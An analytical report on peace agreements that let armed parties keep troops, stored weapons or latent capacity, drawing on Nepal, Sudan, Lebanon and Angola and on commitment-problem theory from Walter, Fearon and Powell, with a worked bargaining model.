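# Disarmament agreements that leave a party its armed capacity: credibility and failure

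## Which agreements leave a party its armed capacity?

Some peace and disarmament agreements let a signatory keep its soldiers, its stored guns, or the factories and staff to make weapons again. One example comes from Nepal, where a civil war between the government and Maoist rebels began in 1996 and ended in November 2006. The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006, in the PA-X database of peace agreements) followed in December. It required the rebel army to move into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones and put its weapons into storage containers. The United Nations supplied a lock for each container, a camera, and a siren that would sound if anyone opened the door outside an inspection, but the Maoist camp commander kept the key.

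He could therefore rearm his troops whenever he chose. The monitors in the UN office would hear the siren and report the breach, but they were civilians and could not stop him. The government's army stayed in barracks and locked up an equal number of weapons on similar terms.

*Armed capacity* here means the troops and weapons a party could fight with after signing, or the means to rebuild them. *Retained force* is the part of that capacity that an agreement lets a party keep, or that the party keeps in practice. It protects the party if the other side breaks the agreement, but it also lets the party break the agreement itself. The guns in the Nepalese containers served both purposes, and no lock can allow one use while preventing the other.

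Governments dislike agreements that let the other side keep its forces, since a state normally claims the sole right to use force on its territory. They accept them because the other side has not lost. *Security*, a book chapter on the military terms of peace agreements, describes an episode from the Yemen talks of 2015. UN security experts gave the UN envoy, Jamal Benomar, a standard plan under which the Houthi militia would disarm or join the national army. The Houthis had taken the capital days before, and their fighters were staffing a checkpoint at the front gate of the hotel. Benomar suggested that they walk to the gate and present the plan to the fighters.

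The same chapter cites the Bertelsmann Transformation Index for 2014, in which only about half of the countries in a post-conflict transition had a full monopoly of force. Roughly 40 percent had a partial monopoly, and the rest had none. It is therefore fairly common after a war for a state to have soldiers on its territory that it doesn't control, though many of these governments never agreed to share force.

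### Four forms of retained force

| Form | Case | Who holds the weapons or the key | How long it should last | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing force | Sudan, 2005 | The southern army, under its own command | Six-year interim period | A referendum on southern independence |
| Stored weapons | Nepal, 2006 | The Maoist camp commander has the key; the UN watches the door | Temporary, until the parties settle the fighters' future | Integration or discharge of the fighters |
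| Ceiling | Germany, 1919 | The German state, with at most 100,000 soldiers | No end date | Nothing definite; the treaty spoke of a general limitation of arms to come |
| Latent capacity | Iran, 2015 | The Iranian state runs the plants; international inspectors watch | 10 to 15 years for the main limits | The limits lapse by the calendar |

A party retains its armed capacity most completely when it keeps a standing force. Under Sudan's Comprehensive Peace Agreement, the south kept its own army alongside the state's, and both sides contributed soldiers to a limited number of joint units. These units were to become the core of a single army if the south voted to stay in Sudan, while a vote to leave would create two states. According to *Security*, negotiators mostly use this arrangement when an agreement postpones deciding a region's final status, or when an armed group doubts that the deal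 will last. The Dayton Accords of 1995 similarly let Bosnia's two constituent units keep separate armies in the interim, and the country got a joint command and a national defence ministry only in 2005.

A party that stores its weapons gives up much more in daily life than one whose fighters keep them, because fighters without rifles cannot man a roadblock or collect a tax. In a crisis, the difference shrinks to the time it takes to open a container, so much depends on who has the key and how far the fighters sleep from the store.

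A *ceiling* limits the number of weapons or troops a party may have, rather than banning them. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men, which could train, parade and recruit in the open. A ceiling is harder to inspect than a ban in one respect. Finding a single tank proves a breach of a ban on tanks, but soldiers over a limit look like permitted ones, so inspectors have to count them all.

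*Latent capacity* means the factories, materials, knowledge and staff that a party could use to make banned weapons again. Iran does not fit this definition perfectly, since it had no bomb to hand over in 2015. But that year's nuclear deal left it with enrichment plants and the people who ran them, and was meant to lengthen its breakout time, which is the time a party would need to obtain the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. Proposed limits on AI training belong in this comparison because a company or state that agreed not to run training computations above a certain size would still own the chips, employ the staff and know the methods. Like an enrichment plant, these would have permitted everyday uses but could also be used to exceed the limit.

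### Written terms, loopholes and hidden weapons

The forms describe what armed capacity a party keeps. How the party comes to keep it matters about as much, because that determines what the other side knows.

In Nepal and Sudan, written terms let a party keep its armed capacity. Nepal's Maoists stored their weapons in containers, and southern Sudan kept its own army. Both sides in each country signed these terms, so both could plan for them. The Nepalese agreement required each Maoist site commander to list every weapon by type, calibre and serial number, and every member of his unit by name. It also fixed the number of guns that could stay outside the containers for guard duty at 30 for each main camp and 15 for each satellite camp, or 525 in total.

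Other parties keep their weapons through exemption or ambiguity. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended Lebanon's civil war, called on all militias to disband and hand their weapons to the state within six months. Hezbollah kept its weapons, arguing that it was a resistance movement against Israeli occupation and not a militia. Such a loophole is worse than a generous written term in at least one way, because the two sides can disagree for decades about whether a violation has occurred. Inspectors cannot settle the dispute, since it is about whom the rule covers.

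A party can also declare some of its weapons and hide the rest. The Maoists were accused of this soon after the UN began to register their arms. The figures in Nepali Times add up to 3,427 registered weapons, including 2,403 rifles and 91 mortars, but a source told the paper that the Maoists had captured 4,514 from the army and police during the war. Their leader, known as Prachanda, explained the difference by saying, "Some were washed away by rivers, others were reduced to ashes." The paper also reported accusations that the party had kept its experienced guerrillas outside the camps and filled the camps with new recruits.

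The gap of nearly 1,100 guns suggests that the Maoists left some weapons unregistered, but it is weak evidence. The higher figure comes from one unnamed source, and armies do lose and break weapons. But the registered total included 232 muskets, which the rebels are unlikely to have taken from soldiers, so the shortfall in modern arms may have been larger than the overall gap. The UN mission called on the Maoists to report all unregistered arms. UN News (2007) reported that the mission would investigate any reports of such weapons outside the camps and treat them as a violation. It could do little more, because an inventory only lets inspectors check the weapons on the list, and they depend on tips and luck to find the others.

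### How an armed group is supposed to disappear

The standard way to end a party's armed capacity is disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR). The Inter-Agency Working Group on DDR's *Briefing Note for Senior Managers* (2019) gives the United Nations' official definitions. Disarmament is the collection, documentation, control and disposal of weapons and ammunition. Demobilisation is the formal and controlled discharge of fighters from their units, followed by up to a year of help with food, clothes, shelter or training. Reintegration is a long process, with no fixed end, in which former fighters acquire civilian status and find steady work.

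The working group also lists four preconditions for a viable DDR programme: a signed ceasefire or peace agreement, trust in the peace process, willingness among the warring parties, and a minimum guarantee of security. A group that keeps its guns will claim to lack trust and security. The list is sensible advice, but it describes situations in which disarmament would be easy anyway. The revised UN standards of 2019 offer tools for places where these conditions are missing, including mixed patrols of state and non-state fighters.

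*Cantonment* means gathering fighters in agreed camps where monitors can count and watch them. The UN places it in the first stage of demobilisation, and the two are easily confused, but dissolving the force takes a separate decision. In Nepal, the agreement kept the normal Maoist chain of command in charge of the camps and allowed ordinary training, except with live fire. The Maoists therefore still had an army, and it was more concentrated in the camps than it had been in the hills.

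*Decommissioning* goes further than storage because the party puts its weapons permanently beyond use, usually before witnesses. Storage depends on the party keeping its promise to leave the weapons locked up. A party that has destroyed its weapons can't retrieve them, though it can buy more if it has the money.

*Integration* absorbs an armed group's fighters into the state's army or police. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) lists ways peace agreements have arranged it. Some agreements, as in Côte d'Ivoire, merge the rebels into the existing army. Others, as in Liberia, create a new army that draws on both sides, an approach Bell and colleagues think is often more successful. Negotiators then have to decide how to divide posts and ranks. In Burundi, the Arusha agreement of 2000 barred any one ethnic group from filling more than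 half of the national force, and a later agreement with the main rebel movement split the posts 60 to 40 between government and rebels. In Mozambique, two generals of equal rank, one from each side, had to sign military orders for them to be valid.

Whether integration ends a party's separate force depends on who commands the fighters afterwards. Bell and colleagues warn of "forces within forces", units that wear the national uniform but still answer to their old leaders. This can attract a group to integration, because the group keeps some ability to defend itself without formally challenging the state's monopoly on force. An official count of integrated fighters is therefore weak evidence of how many armies a country has.

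Nepal ended up with one army more than five years after the weapons containers were installed. In April 2012 the Maoist party let the national army take the weapons, and the army had all of them within a day, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* entry on Nepal. The Hindu reported that about 9,700 fighters who had opted for integration were still in the camps then. Only a little over 1,450 had joined the national army when the process closed that autumn, according to The Hindu's *‘One country two armies’ situation ends in Nepal* (2012).

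Somebody must check each of these steps, through both monitoring and verification. *Monitoring* collects information on what a party does, and *verification* uses that information to judge whether the party complies. Ross (2017), in *Civil Society's Role in Monitoring and Verifying Peace Agreements*, makes this distinction and adds that verification is rarely as impartial as it should be, because the people judging know what a finding of violation may set off. In Nepal, monitoring included cameras, inventories and unannounced visits to the camps, while a joint committee with a UN chair and members from both armies supervised compliance. Such a system can fail because monitoring misses something or because the committee cannot agree on what the evidence means.

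Ross also argues that monitors can only verify a provision that is specific enough, with timelines and benchmarks to measure against, so ambiguity is useful to a party that wants to keep its arms. Ross adds that verification does not enforce an agreement. If the only penalty is retaliation by the other side, an accurate finding of a breach can help wreck the agreement.

### Why civil wars usually have to end in one army

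Two countries that make peace can keep separate armed forces, but the sides in a civil war usually have to merge theirs. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (1997) used this difference to explain why civil war settlements fail. By her count, 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20 percent of civil wars. She thought civil war enemies could still compromise. The sides held formal peace talks in 17 of her 41 civil wars, and 94 percent of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

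On Walter's account, the difference lies in the parties' position after they sign. States keep their borders and armies, and they can add allies, buffer zones and early warning systems. If the other side attacks anyway, they are roughly as able to fight as before, perhaps more so if they used the pause to restock. Peace treaties between states often impose cuts, but Walter notes that these do not leave the adversaries defenceless. Under the Treaty of Versailles, for example, even a defeated Germany kept an army of 100,000 men.

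The sides in a civil war share a territory and, if the settlement works, a government. A second army under separate command would leave it unclear who rules. So each side must at some point give up the force that has protected it and trust its safety to institutions that are new, untested and full of recent enemies. Walter argues that disarmament can be gradual, reciprocal or late, but in a civil war "it can never be avoided", and an opponent need only wait until the other side can no longer defend itself. This is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

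Walter's claim that civil war adversaries cannot keep separate forces holds up well as a description of where most settlements are meant to end up, but it is much less accurate about their first five or ten years. In those years, a retained force either reassures the party that keeps it enough to carry on with the deal or gives that party the means to leave it. Bosnia's armies stayed separate for ten years, at first with NATO troops in near total control of the use of force. Southern Sudan kept its army throughout the interim period and never had to merge it, because the south became a separate state, which is the one way out that her argument leaves open. Lebanon is harder to reconcile with her claim, because a second army remained for decades after the peace agreement.

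## Why is a promise of peace hard to believe, and what does a retained force change?

Most negotiations end in a settlement. In the United States, about 95 percent of civil lawsuits are settled out of court, and unions and managers reach agreement 85 percent of the time. *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter, 1997) compares these figures with 29 large civil wars from 1940 to 1992. The sides signed a settlement in 13 of them, but only eight of the settlements lasted five years. This is odd, since continuing a civil war is much worse for the sides than going to trial.

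If a company breaks a settlement, the other party can take it to court, but rebels who have handed in their weapons have no court to go to if the government breaks a peace agreement. A retained force can ease this commitment problem or make it worse, depending on its size.

### How disarming undermines the deal

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce an agreement to leave each other alone, neither can rely on the other to keep it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often prevent cheating by punishing it the next time, but a gunslinger who has been cheated is dead and can't punish anyone.

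The two gunslingers stay equally dangerous throughout, whereas a disarmament deal changes how strong the sides are. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a side that will be stronger next year would like to promise today that it won't use its new strength to demand more. But next year it will have good reason to demand more, and the other side will be too weak to refuse. Both know this now, so the declining side may fight while its odds are still good. It fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. The sides can therefore end up in a war that leaves both worse off than a deal would have, even though neither is lying or mistaken about the other's motives.

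In most of Fearon's cases, the shift in power comes from outside the deal, for example from economic growth, but in a civil war the agreement itself causes it. His nearest parallel is bargaining over strategic territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they did not trust him to stop there, and the result was a war both sides had wanted to avoid. A party that gives up its rifles, like a state that gives up such islands, loses some of its ability to resist the next demand.

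Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, points out that disarmament tempts the stronger side either to attack or to leave its former enemies alive and set up a one-party state. Rebels who disarm also lose their means of enforcing the rest of the agreement, including elections and land reform, so they have reason to treat even a small violation as the start of something worse.

People can miss all this if they look only at the terms on offer. Duck of Minerva's *Classroom Activity* (2014), a post on a political science blog, describes an exercise in which students played a rebel group. The government offered them reasonable terms if they disarmed, and many accepted. They did not yet know about the second stage, in which rebels who had held out could get an agreement that left them much less vulnerable. The exercise was a teaching aid and is not evidence about real rebels,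 but it shows how an offer with reasonable terms can still be risky because of what could happen after a group accepts it.

How much power has to shift before a deal becomes impossible? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars, first strikes and quarrels over strategic territory share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The side that is about to grow stronger can offer the other everything on the table today. It can also offer whatever it would still be willing to give once it is strong. If the total is less than the other side can get by fighting now, there will be a war. In Powell's version of the preventive war model, war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of victory is about to grow by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights when

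Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the declining side will fight over any shift in power larger than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points. A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. A party that keeps more of its arms loses less power when it signs, and this is the basic theoretical case for letting it keep some.

Fearon also sets out a rival explanation, that the sides may fight because they misjudge each other. Each knows its own strength and resolve better than its enemy does, and each has reasons to exaggerate them. Powell thinks this explains long wars poorly. After a few years of fighting, the sides usually know each other's capabilities well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. This is at best indirect support for the commitment problem, because wars can also last for other reasons, such as leaders who make money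 from them.

### A worked example

This report's own example adapts Fearon's condition for first strikes, using invented numbers. Everything the two sides are fighting over is worth 1 in total. The deal gives the rebels a share x and the government the rest. If war resumed and neither side had the advantage of surprise, the rebels would win everything with probability p, which grows with the force they retain. Each side loses c in a war, whoever wins, and striking first adds f to the attacker's chance of winning.

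Rebels who attack first win with probability p + f and pay the cost of war, so attacking is worth p + f − c to them. They keep the deal if their share is at least that large. If the government attacks first, the rebels' chance falls to p − f, and attacking is worth 1 − (p − f) − c to the government. It keeps the deal if its own share, 1 − x, is at least that large. Both conditions together give

p + f − c ≤ x ≤ p − f + c

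Now let x = 0.30, c = 0.15 and f = 0.05. The deal holds for any p from 0.20 to 0.40.

| Rebels' chance, p | First-strike advantage, f | Rebels' gain from attacking first (the deal gives 0.30) | Government's gain from attacking first (the deal gives 0.70) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, after near-total disarmament | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.85 | The government reneges |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | The deal just holds |
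| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | The deal holds |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | The deal just holds |
| 0.50, after secret rearmament | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The rebels renege |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 | Each side wants to strike first |

At p = 0.05, the rebels have handed in nearly all their weapons, and the government does better by attacking than by keeping its word. It might not need to attack, because it could cut the rebels' share to 0.15, the most it would concede to avoid a war, and they would have to accept.

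The rebels can foresee this. Suppose their chance of winning is 0.30 before they disarm. They can expect 0.20 if they attack at once, but can count on only 0.15 after disarming. So they fight, although a share of 0.30 would have left each side 0.10 better off than attacking first would. As in Powell's mechanism, the deal fails because disarmament lowers the rebels' chance of winning by 0.25, while the range of shares that both sides would honour is only 0.20 wide.

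At p = 0.50, the rebels are the ones tempted to attack. Suppose they signed when their chance was 0.30 and then smuggled in weapons. An attack is now worth 0.40 to them, more than the deal gives. If they had rearmed openly, the government could have offered them more, and any share from 0.40 to 0.60 would have held. Because they rearmed secretly, the government doesn't know its offer is now too low.

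If f is larger than c, no share works, whatever the value of p. In the last row, where the first-strike advantage is 0.20, the two sides expect 0.35 and 0.75 from attacking first. Together they expect 1.10, but there is only 1 to share. Both would still prefer the deal to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but each knows that the other does better by attacking than by waiting.

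Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would want to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages make other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable deals. In the example, raising f from 0.05 to 0.14 shrinks that range from 0.20 to 0.02. Negotiators would then have to judge the military balance almost perfectly.

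The size of a retained force has to suit the political terms of the deal. A force that gives the rebels a 0.30 chance of winning steadies a deal that gives them a 0.30 share, but it would wreck one that gave them 0.10, because they would do better by fighting. The type of force also matters. Troops dug into their home region mainly make an attack on them harder, while an armoured column near the capital is useful for a surprise attack. The sirens on Nepal's weapons containers made it harder for the Maoists to start a war unnoticed, but left them almost as strong as before in a long one.

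The example assumes that both sides know p, but real enemies often disagree about it. Before the war of 1904, Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The example also treats each side as one person. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war if fighting improves its chance of staying in office, even when the country as a whole would lose by it. Finally, the example assumes that a large enough share can make up for any risk. Walter thinks this is often false in civil wars, where a disarmament plan that is 95 percent safe may still be unacceptable to people who would die in the other 5 percent of cases.

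### Outside guarantees

A third-party guarantee provides the missing enforcement. Suppose an outside power will punish whichever side attacks first, reducing the attacker's payoff by 0.15. The disarmed rebels with p = 0.05 can then rely on their share of 0.30, because attacking is now worth 0.70 to the government, the same as the deal. But the government has to believe that the guarantor will act. If it sees only an even chance of that, the punishment must be twice as heavy to have the same effect.

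The guarantor's own promise must also be credible, and Walter gives three conditions for this. The guarantor needs a self-interest in keeping its promise, such as old colonial ties or investments. It needs enough military strength to punish either side, and the willingness to use it. It must also be able to show its resolve, either by stationing enough troops to deter an attack without reinforcements, as Syria did in Lebanon, or by placing a smaller force as a trip wire, as Britain did in Zimbabwe, so that an attack would draw the guarantor in. In Sudan, the Anya-Nya rebels put off signing the 1972 peace agreement until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety.

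Few outsiders meet all three conditions, and the first has a drawback, since a state with interests in the country may well prefer one side. *Peace and War with Endogenous State Capacity* (McBride, Milante and Skaperdas, 2009) allows for outsiders who want to shift the terms in one party's favour or even want the war to continue. Monitors who only verify and warn of an attack are easier to find. They can reduce the advantage of surprise, but they do little for a group too weak to defend itself even with a warning.

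Guarantors also leave eventually, and Walter concedes in her 1997 policy paper that they will rarely stay long enough to see power change hands peacefully over the years. If p is still 0.05 on the day they leave, the government's temptation returns in full. McBride and colleagues similarly argue that the presence of peacekeepers can hide how little the country's own institutions can enforce. A guarantee is therefore temporary, and its value depends on what the parties build while it lasts. Most of the successful settlements in Walter's cases had a guarantee, but this doesn't show that guarantees cause peace, because guarantors may pick the easier wars.

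### Disarming in small, reciprocal steps

The parties could also try to avoid the sudden shift in power by disarming at the same time and rate, or by recruiting a new national army before they dissolve the old ones. If both sides cut their forces in proportion, p need not change. Fearon notes that a rising power can have good reason to limit its own strength, because doing so may save it from attack. Nepal's government did something similar when it locked up as many weapons as the Maoists did.

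Powell describes an earlier model by Fearon that is relevant to steps of this kind, though it deals with territory. Two states bargain over land, and the more land a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war. If that chance changes smoothly as land changes hands, the states never fight. One state repeatedly demands a slice just small enough that the other is indifferent between giving it up and going to war. This avoids war, but the result may be unjust, because a party can lose a great deal in slices that were each too small to be worth fighting over.

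The result no longer holds if gaining a single slice, such as a mountain pass, sharply raises a side's chance of winning. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, war is certain only if that chance jumps by at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth. Disarmament may well involve a jump this large at the step that leaves a group unable to defend itself. The weaker side therefore has good reason to stop just before that step, and the other side has reason to expect this.

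Small steps are also hard to check. A group can hand over rifles and send soldiers home while keeping its best regiments on alert and its supply lines open. Hidden weapons matter more as the process goes on, because a few hundred rifles that make little difference between two armies could decide a fight between two disarmed parties. In the example, f probably grows as the total number of weapons falls. Reciprocal disarmament could then become more dangerous towards the end even if it kept p constant.

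Walter thinks that gestures meant to settle these doubts by proving a side's peaceful intent tend to fail. Disarming first would be convincing, but it is so dangerous that even a sincere group avoids it, and an insincere group can easily copy safer gestures. She quotes an American police officer who supervised local police in Bosnia: "They can hide anything they want to from us."

### Sharing office and command

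Power-sharing is meant to protect a group after the guarantor has left and the group's own army has dissolved. Each side gets posts that the other can't take away by winning an election. Colombia's Conservatives and Liberals agreed in 1957 to share the presidency, and Lebanon's Christians and Muslims formed a cabinet in 1958 with equal numbers from the government and the opposition. Walter's 1997 paper calls this a form of "mutual hostage taking". It makes breaking the deal more harmful to the side that breaks it, since a president who turns on his partners also breaks up his own government.

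A shared army can make a promise of peace easier to believe because it leaves the weaker side with some force. Walter (1999) suggests splitting the soldiers equally between the factions and putting one faction's officers in charge of the other's troops. A president would then find it hard to order an attack on a group that supplies half of his army.

Government posts protect a party only as far as the institutions behind them work, and after a civil war these are usually weak. Ministers can't protect anyone if their orders are ignored. Shared government also works badly. Cambodia had two prime ministers from 1993, and their infighting paralysed the government until a coup in 1997. Walter suspects that recent enemies may like this paralysis because a government that can't act can't harm them. She also expects such governments to fall eventually unless they give way to more open and efficient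 ones.

Mozambique shows how much power-sharing can depend on force. The government, led by the FRELIMO party, and the RENAMO rebels had settled their main political disputes by early 1992, but they negotiated over guarantees for months more. RENAMO signed that October, after FRELIMO had accepted a large UN role in the transition and the two leaders had agreed on an army with 15,000 soldiers from each side. RENAMO could also stay in the regions it held until the elections. FRELIMO won the presidency in 1994 and refused to form a coalition, as RENAMO had feared. RENAMO then refused to give up authority in the five provinces where it had won, but it did not go back to war. Walter credits the territory and soldiers it had kept. Her account covers only the first seven years after the accord, and an exhausted country had other reasons not to fight. But the promise of a place in the government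 can't explain the peace, since RENAMO never got one.

### Keeping some arms as insurance

A party can also protect itself by keeping some of its weapons, which is the simplest remedy in the worked example. Rebels who keep enough force to hold p at 0.20 or above can rely on their share without a guarantor, and as long as p stays below 0.40, the government can rely on them too. Walter agrees that some retained ability to fight "serves as insurance against future oppression". McBride and colleagues say that parties to a peace agreement typically maintain their military capacity, whether formally through quotas in the army or informally through militias and arms caches. They see these forces as a deterrent and also as a bargaining tool, because a party with more guns can demand a larger share.

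That second use makes an armed peace expensive. In their model, two equal groups divide an income each year. Institutions protect a fraction s of it, and the groups divide the rest according to how well armed they are. Each ends up spending (1 − s)/4 of the income on arms. With no working institutions, the two together spend half of everything they are sharing, and with s = 0.9 they spend 5 percent. A group may decide that one more war is cheaper than paying this forever. Peace therefore requires at least

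s ≥ 1 − 2D(1 − δ)/δ

where D is the fraction of a year's income that war would destroy and δ is the weight the groups give to next year's income compared with this year's. If war destroys a fifth, groups with δ = 0.5 need institutions that protect at least 60 percent of the income, and more patient groups with δ = 0.8 need 90 percent. One would expect patience to help. It does harm in this model because the winner of a war takes everything from then on and never has to arm again, which is more than most victors of civil wars can count on. The worry about upkeep doesn't depend on that assumption, though. Powell quotes a letter of 1953 in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

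Retained arms also frighten the other side, which can't tell whether they are for defence. Walter warns that a group which hides weapons or holds back its best soldiers may set off the arms race it wanted protection from. Joanna Spear, however, suggests in the chapter *Disarmament and Demobilization* (2002) that limited deception over disarmament can steady a settlement if it makes the factions feel less vulnerable. This seems plausible for a group that cheats mainly out of fear, since a commander with a hidden weapons cache may be more willing to send the rest of his men home.

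However, a hidden cache also serves a group that cheats to gain an advantage, and such concealment has often ended in war, as in Angola. Secret weapons are also a poor deterrent. Suppose the rebels hide enough to raise p to 0.25, but the government believes p is 0.05. The government attacks because it expects to get 0.85, but it gets only 0.65, less than it had under the deal. The rebels drop from 0.30 to 0.05. If the government had known about the weapons, it would have kept the peace.

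Rumours of a cache might deter the government, but they don't reveal what the cache contains. A government that suspects a force large enough to make p = 0.50 would still prefer the deal to a war. But it would also expect the rebels to attack, and then it does better by striking first, which is worth 0.40 to it, than by waiting to be attacked, which is worth 0.30. The rebels could reassure the government by declaring their weapons, but this would also show it where to strike.

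## Why did armed groups that kept their forces return to war in Angola, Myanmar and Sudan?

UNITA, a rebel movement that had fought Angola's government since independence in 1975, signed two peace agreements in the 1990s. It kept an army through both, and both ended in war. The Kachin rebels of northern Myanmar kept their army through a 17-year ceasefire that broke down in 2011. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group with its own commander and income, was legally part of the state's military when it went to war with the army in 2023.

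An armed group clearly started only one of these four wars, when UNITA returned to fighting in Angola in 1992. In the other three, either the state attacked first or the two sides still dispute who did.

### Angola, 1992: an election with two armies still standing

Cuban troops and Soviet weapons had supported Angola's government, while South Africa and the United States had helped UNITA. The government and UNITA signed the Bicesse Accords in May 1991, as the last Cuban troops left. Under the accords, both armies would move into camps. Britain, France and Portugal would supervise their merger into a national army of 50,000, according to *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023), and the remaining soldiers would go home. Angola would hold elections between September and November 1992.

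The UN mission was tiny for this task. It had up to 350 unarmed military observers, or about one for every 470 soldiers in the two armies, according to UN Peacekeeping's history of the operation. Groups drawn equally from the government and UNITA monitored the ceasefire. The observers took the lead in counting troops and weapons, and checked that these groups did their work. In its covering letter to the *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991), the government asked for UN forces to stay until the election. The Security Council set the mandate to expire the day after the vote, just as the losing side would learn that it had lost.

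The UN's own figures, collected in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, show how far the two armies had dissolved by then.

| Date | Stage | Government | UNITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 1991 | In camps | 68,666 of 115,640 | 26,968 of 49,800 |
| 1 August 1992 | In camps | 37 percent | 85 percent |
| 2 September 1992 | Discharged | 54,737 (45 percent) | 7,257 (24 percent) |
| 7 October 1992 | Discharged | 96,620 (about 80 percent) | A much lower proportion |

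On 27 September, two days before the polls opened, the two sides announced that their old armies no longer existed, and the new national army formally came into being. By polling day, most government soldiers had gone home or were about to, while most UNITA soldiers were still in their camps. After the election, UNITA called up even men who had completed the discharge procedure.

More than 91 percent of registered voters took part. The ruling party, the MPLA, won 53.74 percent of the legislative vote to UNITA's 34.1. President José Eduardo dos Santos took 49.57 percent of the presidential vote and UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, took 40.07, so neither had the majority needed to avoid a second round. Dos Santos was less than half a point short, while Savimbi would have needed almost all the votes that had gone to other candidates.

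UNITA alleged massive electoral fraud, but investigators who visited all 18 provinces found no conclusive evidence of it. In early October, eleven former UNITA generals, including the commander of its army, walked out of the new national army. After the official results came out on 17 October, UNITA seized municipalities across the country, and on 31 October heavy fighting broke out in the capital, Luanda. By January 1993 the UN had evacuated 45 of its 67 posts.

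The UN Secretary-General blamed the incomplete fulfilment of the accords: poor demobilisation and weapons storage, a national army formed too late, no neutral police, and no government administration in much of the country. The list is fair, but it doesn't explain why UNITA held back more than the government did. The political terms explain more, because the winner of the presidency would control the state and Bicesse guaranteed the loser no share of it. UNITA's political share was therefore about to shrink to some seats in parliament, while it still had an army that could take provincial capitals.

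Another explanation is that Savimbi would never have accepted defeat, whatever the terms. His conduct in October 1992 fits both explanations equally well, because either fear or ambition would have led him to keep his army together until the votes were counted.

### Angola, 1998: poor rifles and a hidden army

Two years later UNITA was losing and wanted a ceasefire. The government signed the Lusaka Protocol in November 1994 only under intense diplomatic pressure, as Human Rights Watch's *The Lusaka Peace Process* describes. Savimbi left the signing to a subordinate. Three months later the army's chief of staff, General João de Matos, said that the protocol was a mistake in military terms and that only Savimbi's total defeat could bring peace.

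Lusaka filled the political gap left by Bicesse by promising UNITA ministries, embassies and provincial governorships, but its military terms were more one-sided. The United Nations' *Lusaka Protocol* (1994) provides for the cantonment and demilitarisation of "all UNITA military forces", while the government kept its army, which was to absorb about 26,300 of UNITA's soldiers. Both sides openly continued to buy arms after promising to stop.

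The UN presence was larger this time. Sayagues (1999), in *RIGHTS-ANGOLA*, puts it at 7,000. A UN-chaired joint commission heard reports of violations, but Human Rights Watch found that the UN had little inclination to publicise them.

In November 1996 the United Nations (1996) reported that 65,362 UNITA troops had registered in the camps and that 12,494 UNITA personnel had since left without permission.

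| UNITA's deliveries by 18 November 1996 | In the camps | At five other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weapons | 29,583 | 29,723 | 59,306 |
| Crew-served weapons | 4,454 | 4,772 | 9,226 |
| Ammunition (kg) | 8,560 | 637,232 | 645,792 |

The number of weapons handed in was not bad, at nine personal weapons for every ten registered men, although fewer than half of the men could have brought one to the camps themselves. The quality was worse, according to figures for the first four camps that a British minister gave Parliament in March 1996 (Hansard 1996). Of the 16,406 men there, 2,126 were under 17. The men had handed in 19 artillery pieces and one armoured vehicle, and the UN judged 30 to 40 percent of the personal weapons to be in very poor condition or unusable. A movement that had fought a conventional war for years presumably owned better equipment.

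UNITA replied that it had lost much of its equipment in the fighting of late 1994, which was possible. But in October 1996 UN staff found a company's worth of weapons in a warehouse at Negage, and UNITA refused for weeks to help move them. The UN force commander concluded that UNITA had not fully carried out the protocol and should hand over substantially more weapons. The Angola Peace Monitor (1996) reported that UNITA then delivered another 597 personal and 403 crew-served weapons, and that the UN's next report no longer mentioned the need for more.

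UNITA also had reason to be cautious, because giving up soldiers and territory had brought no quick reward. By November 1996 officials had selected 16,152 of its soldiers for the national army, but all of them were still waiting in the camps. The UN blamed the slow selection on the government's restrictive criteria. Government troops had also moved into areas that UNITA had vacated.

Diamonds allowed UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, to wait. The group controlled mines in the north-east that could finance either a political party or an army, and the UN had reports that UNITA had turned some of its police there into "mining police". In June 1997 the government took 10 to 15 percent of UNITA's diamond areas by force. Late that year, attention turned to the Luzamba mining area. Analysts cited in the Angola Peace Monitor (1997) thought that handing it over would bring UNITA legal revenue and give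 its leaders a place in the country's ruling elite, whereas further delay would suggest that Savimbi wanted illegal diamonds to pay for armed opposition.

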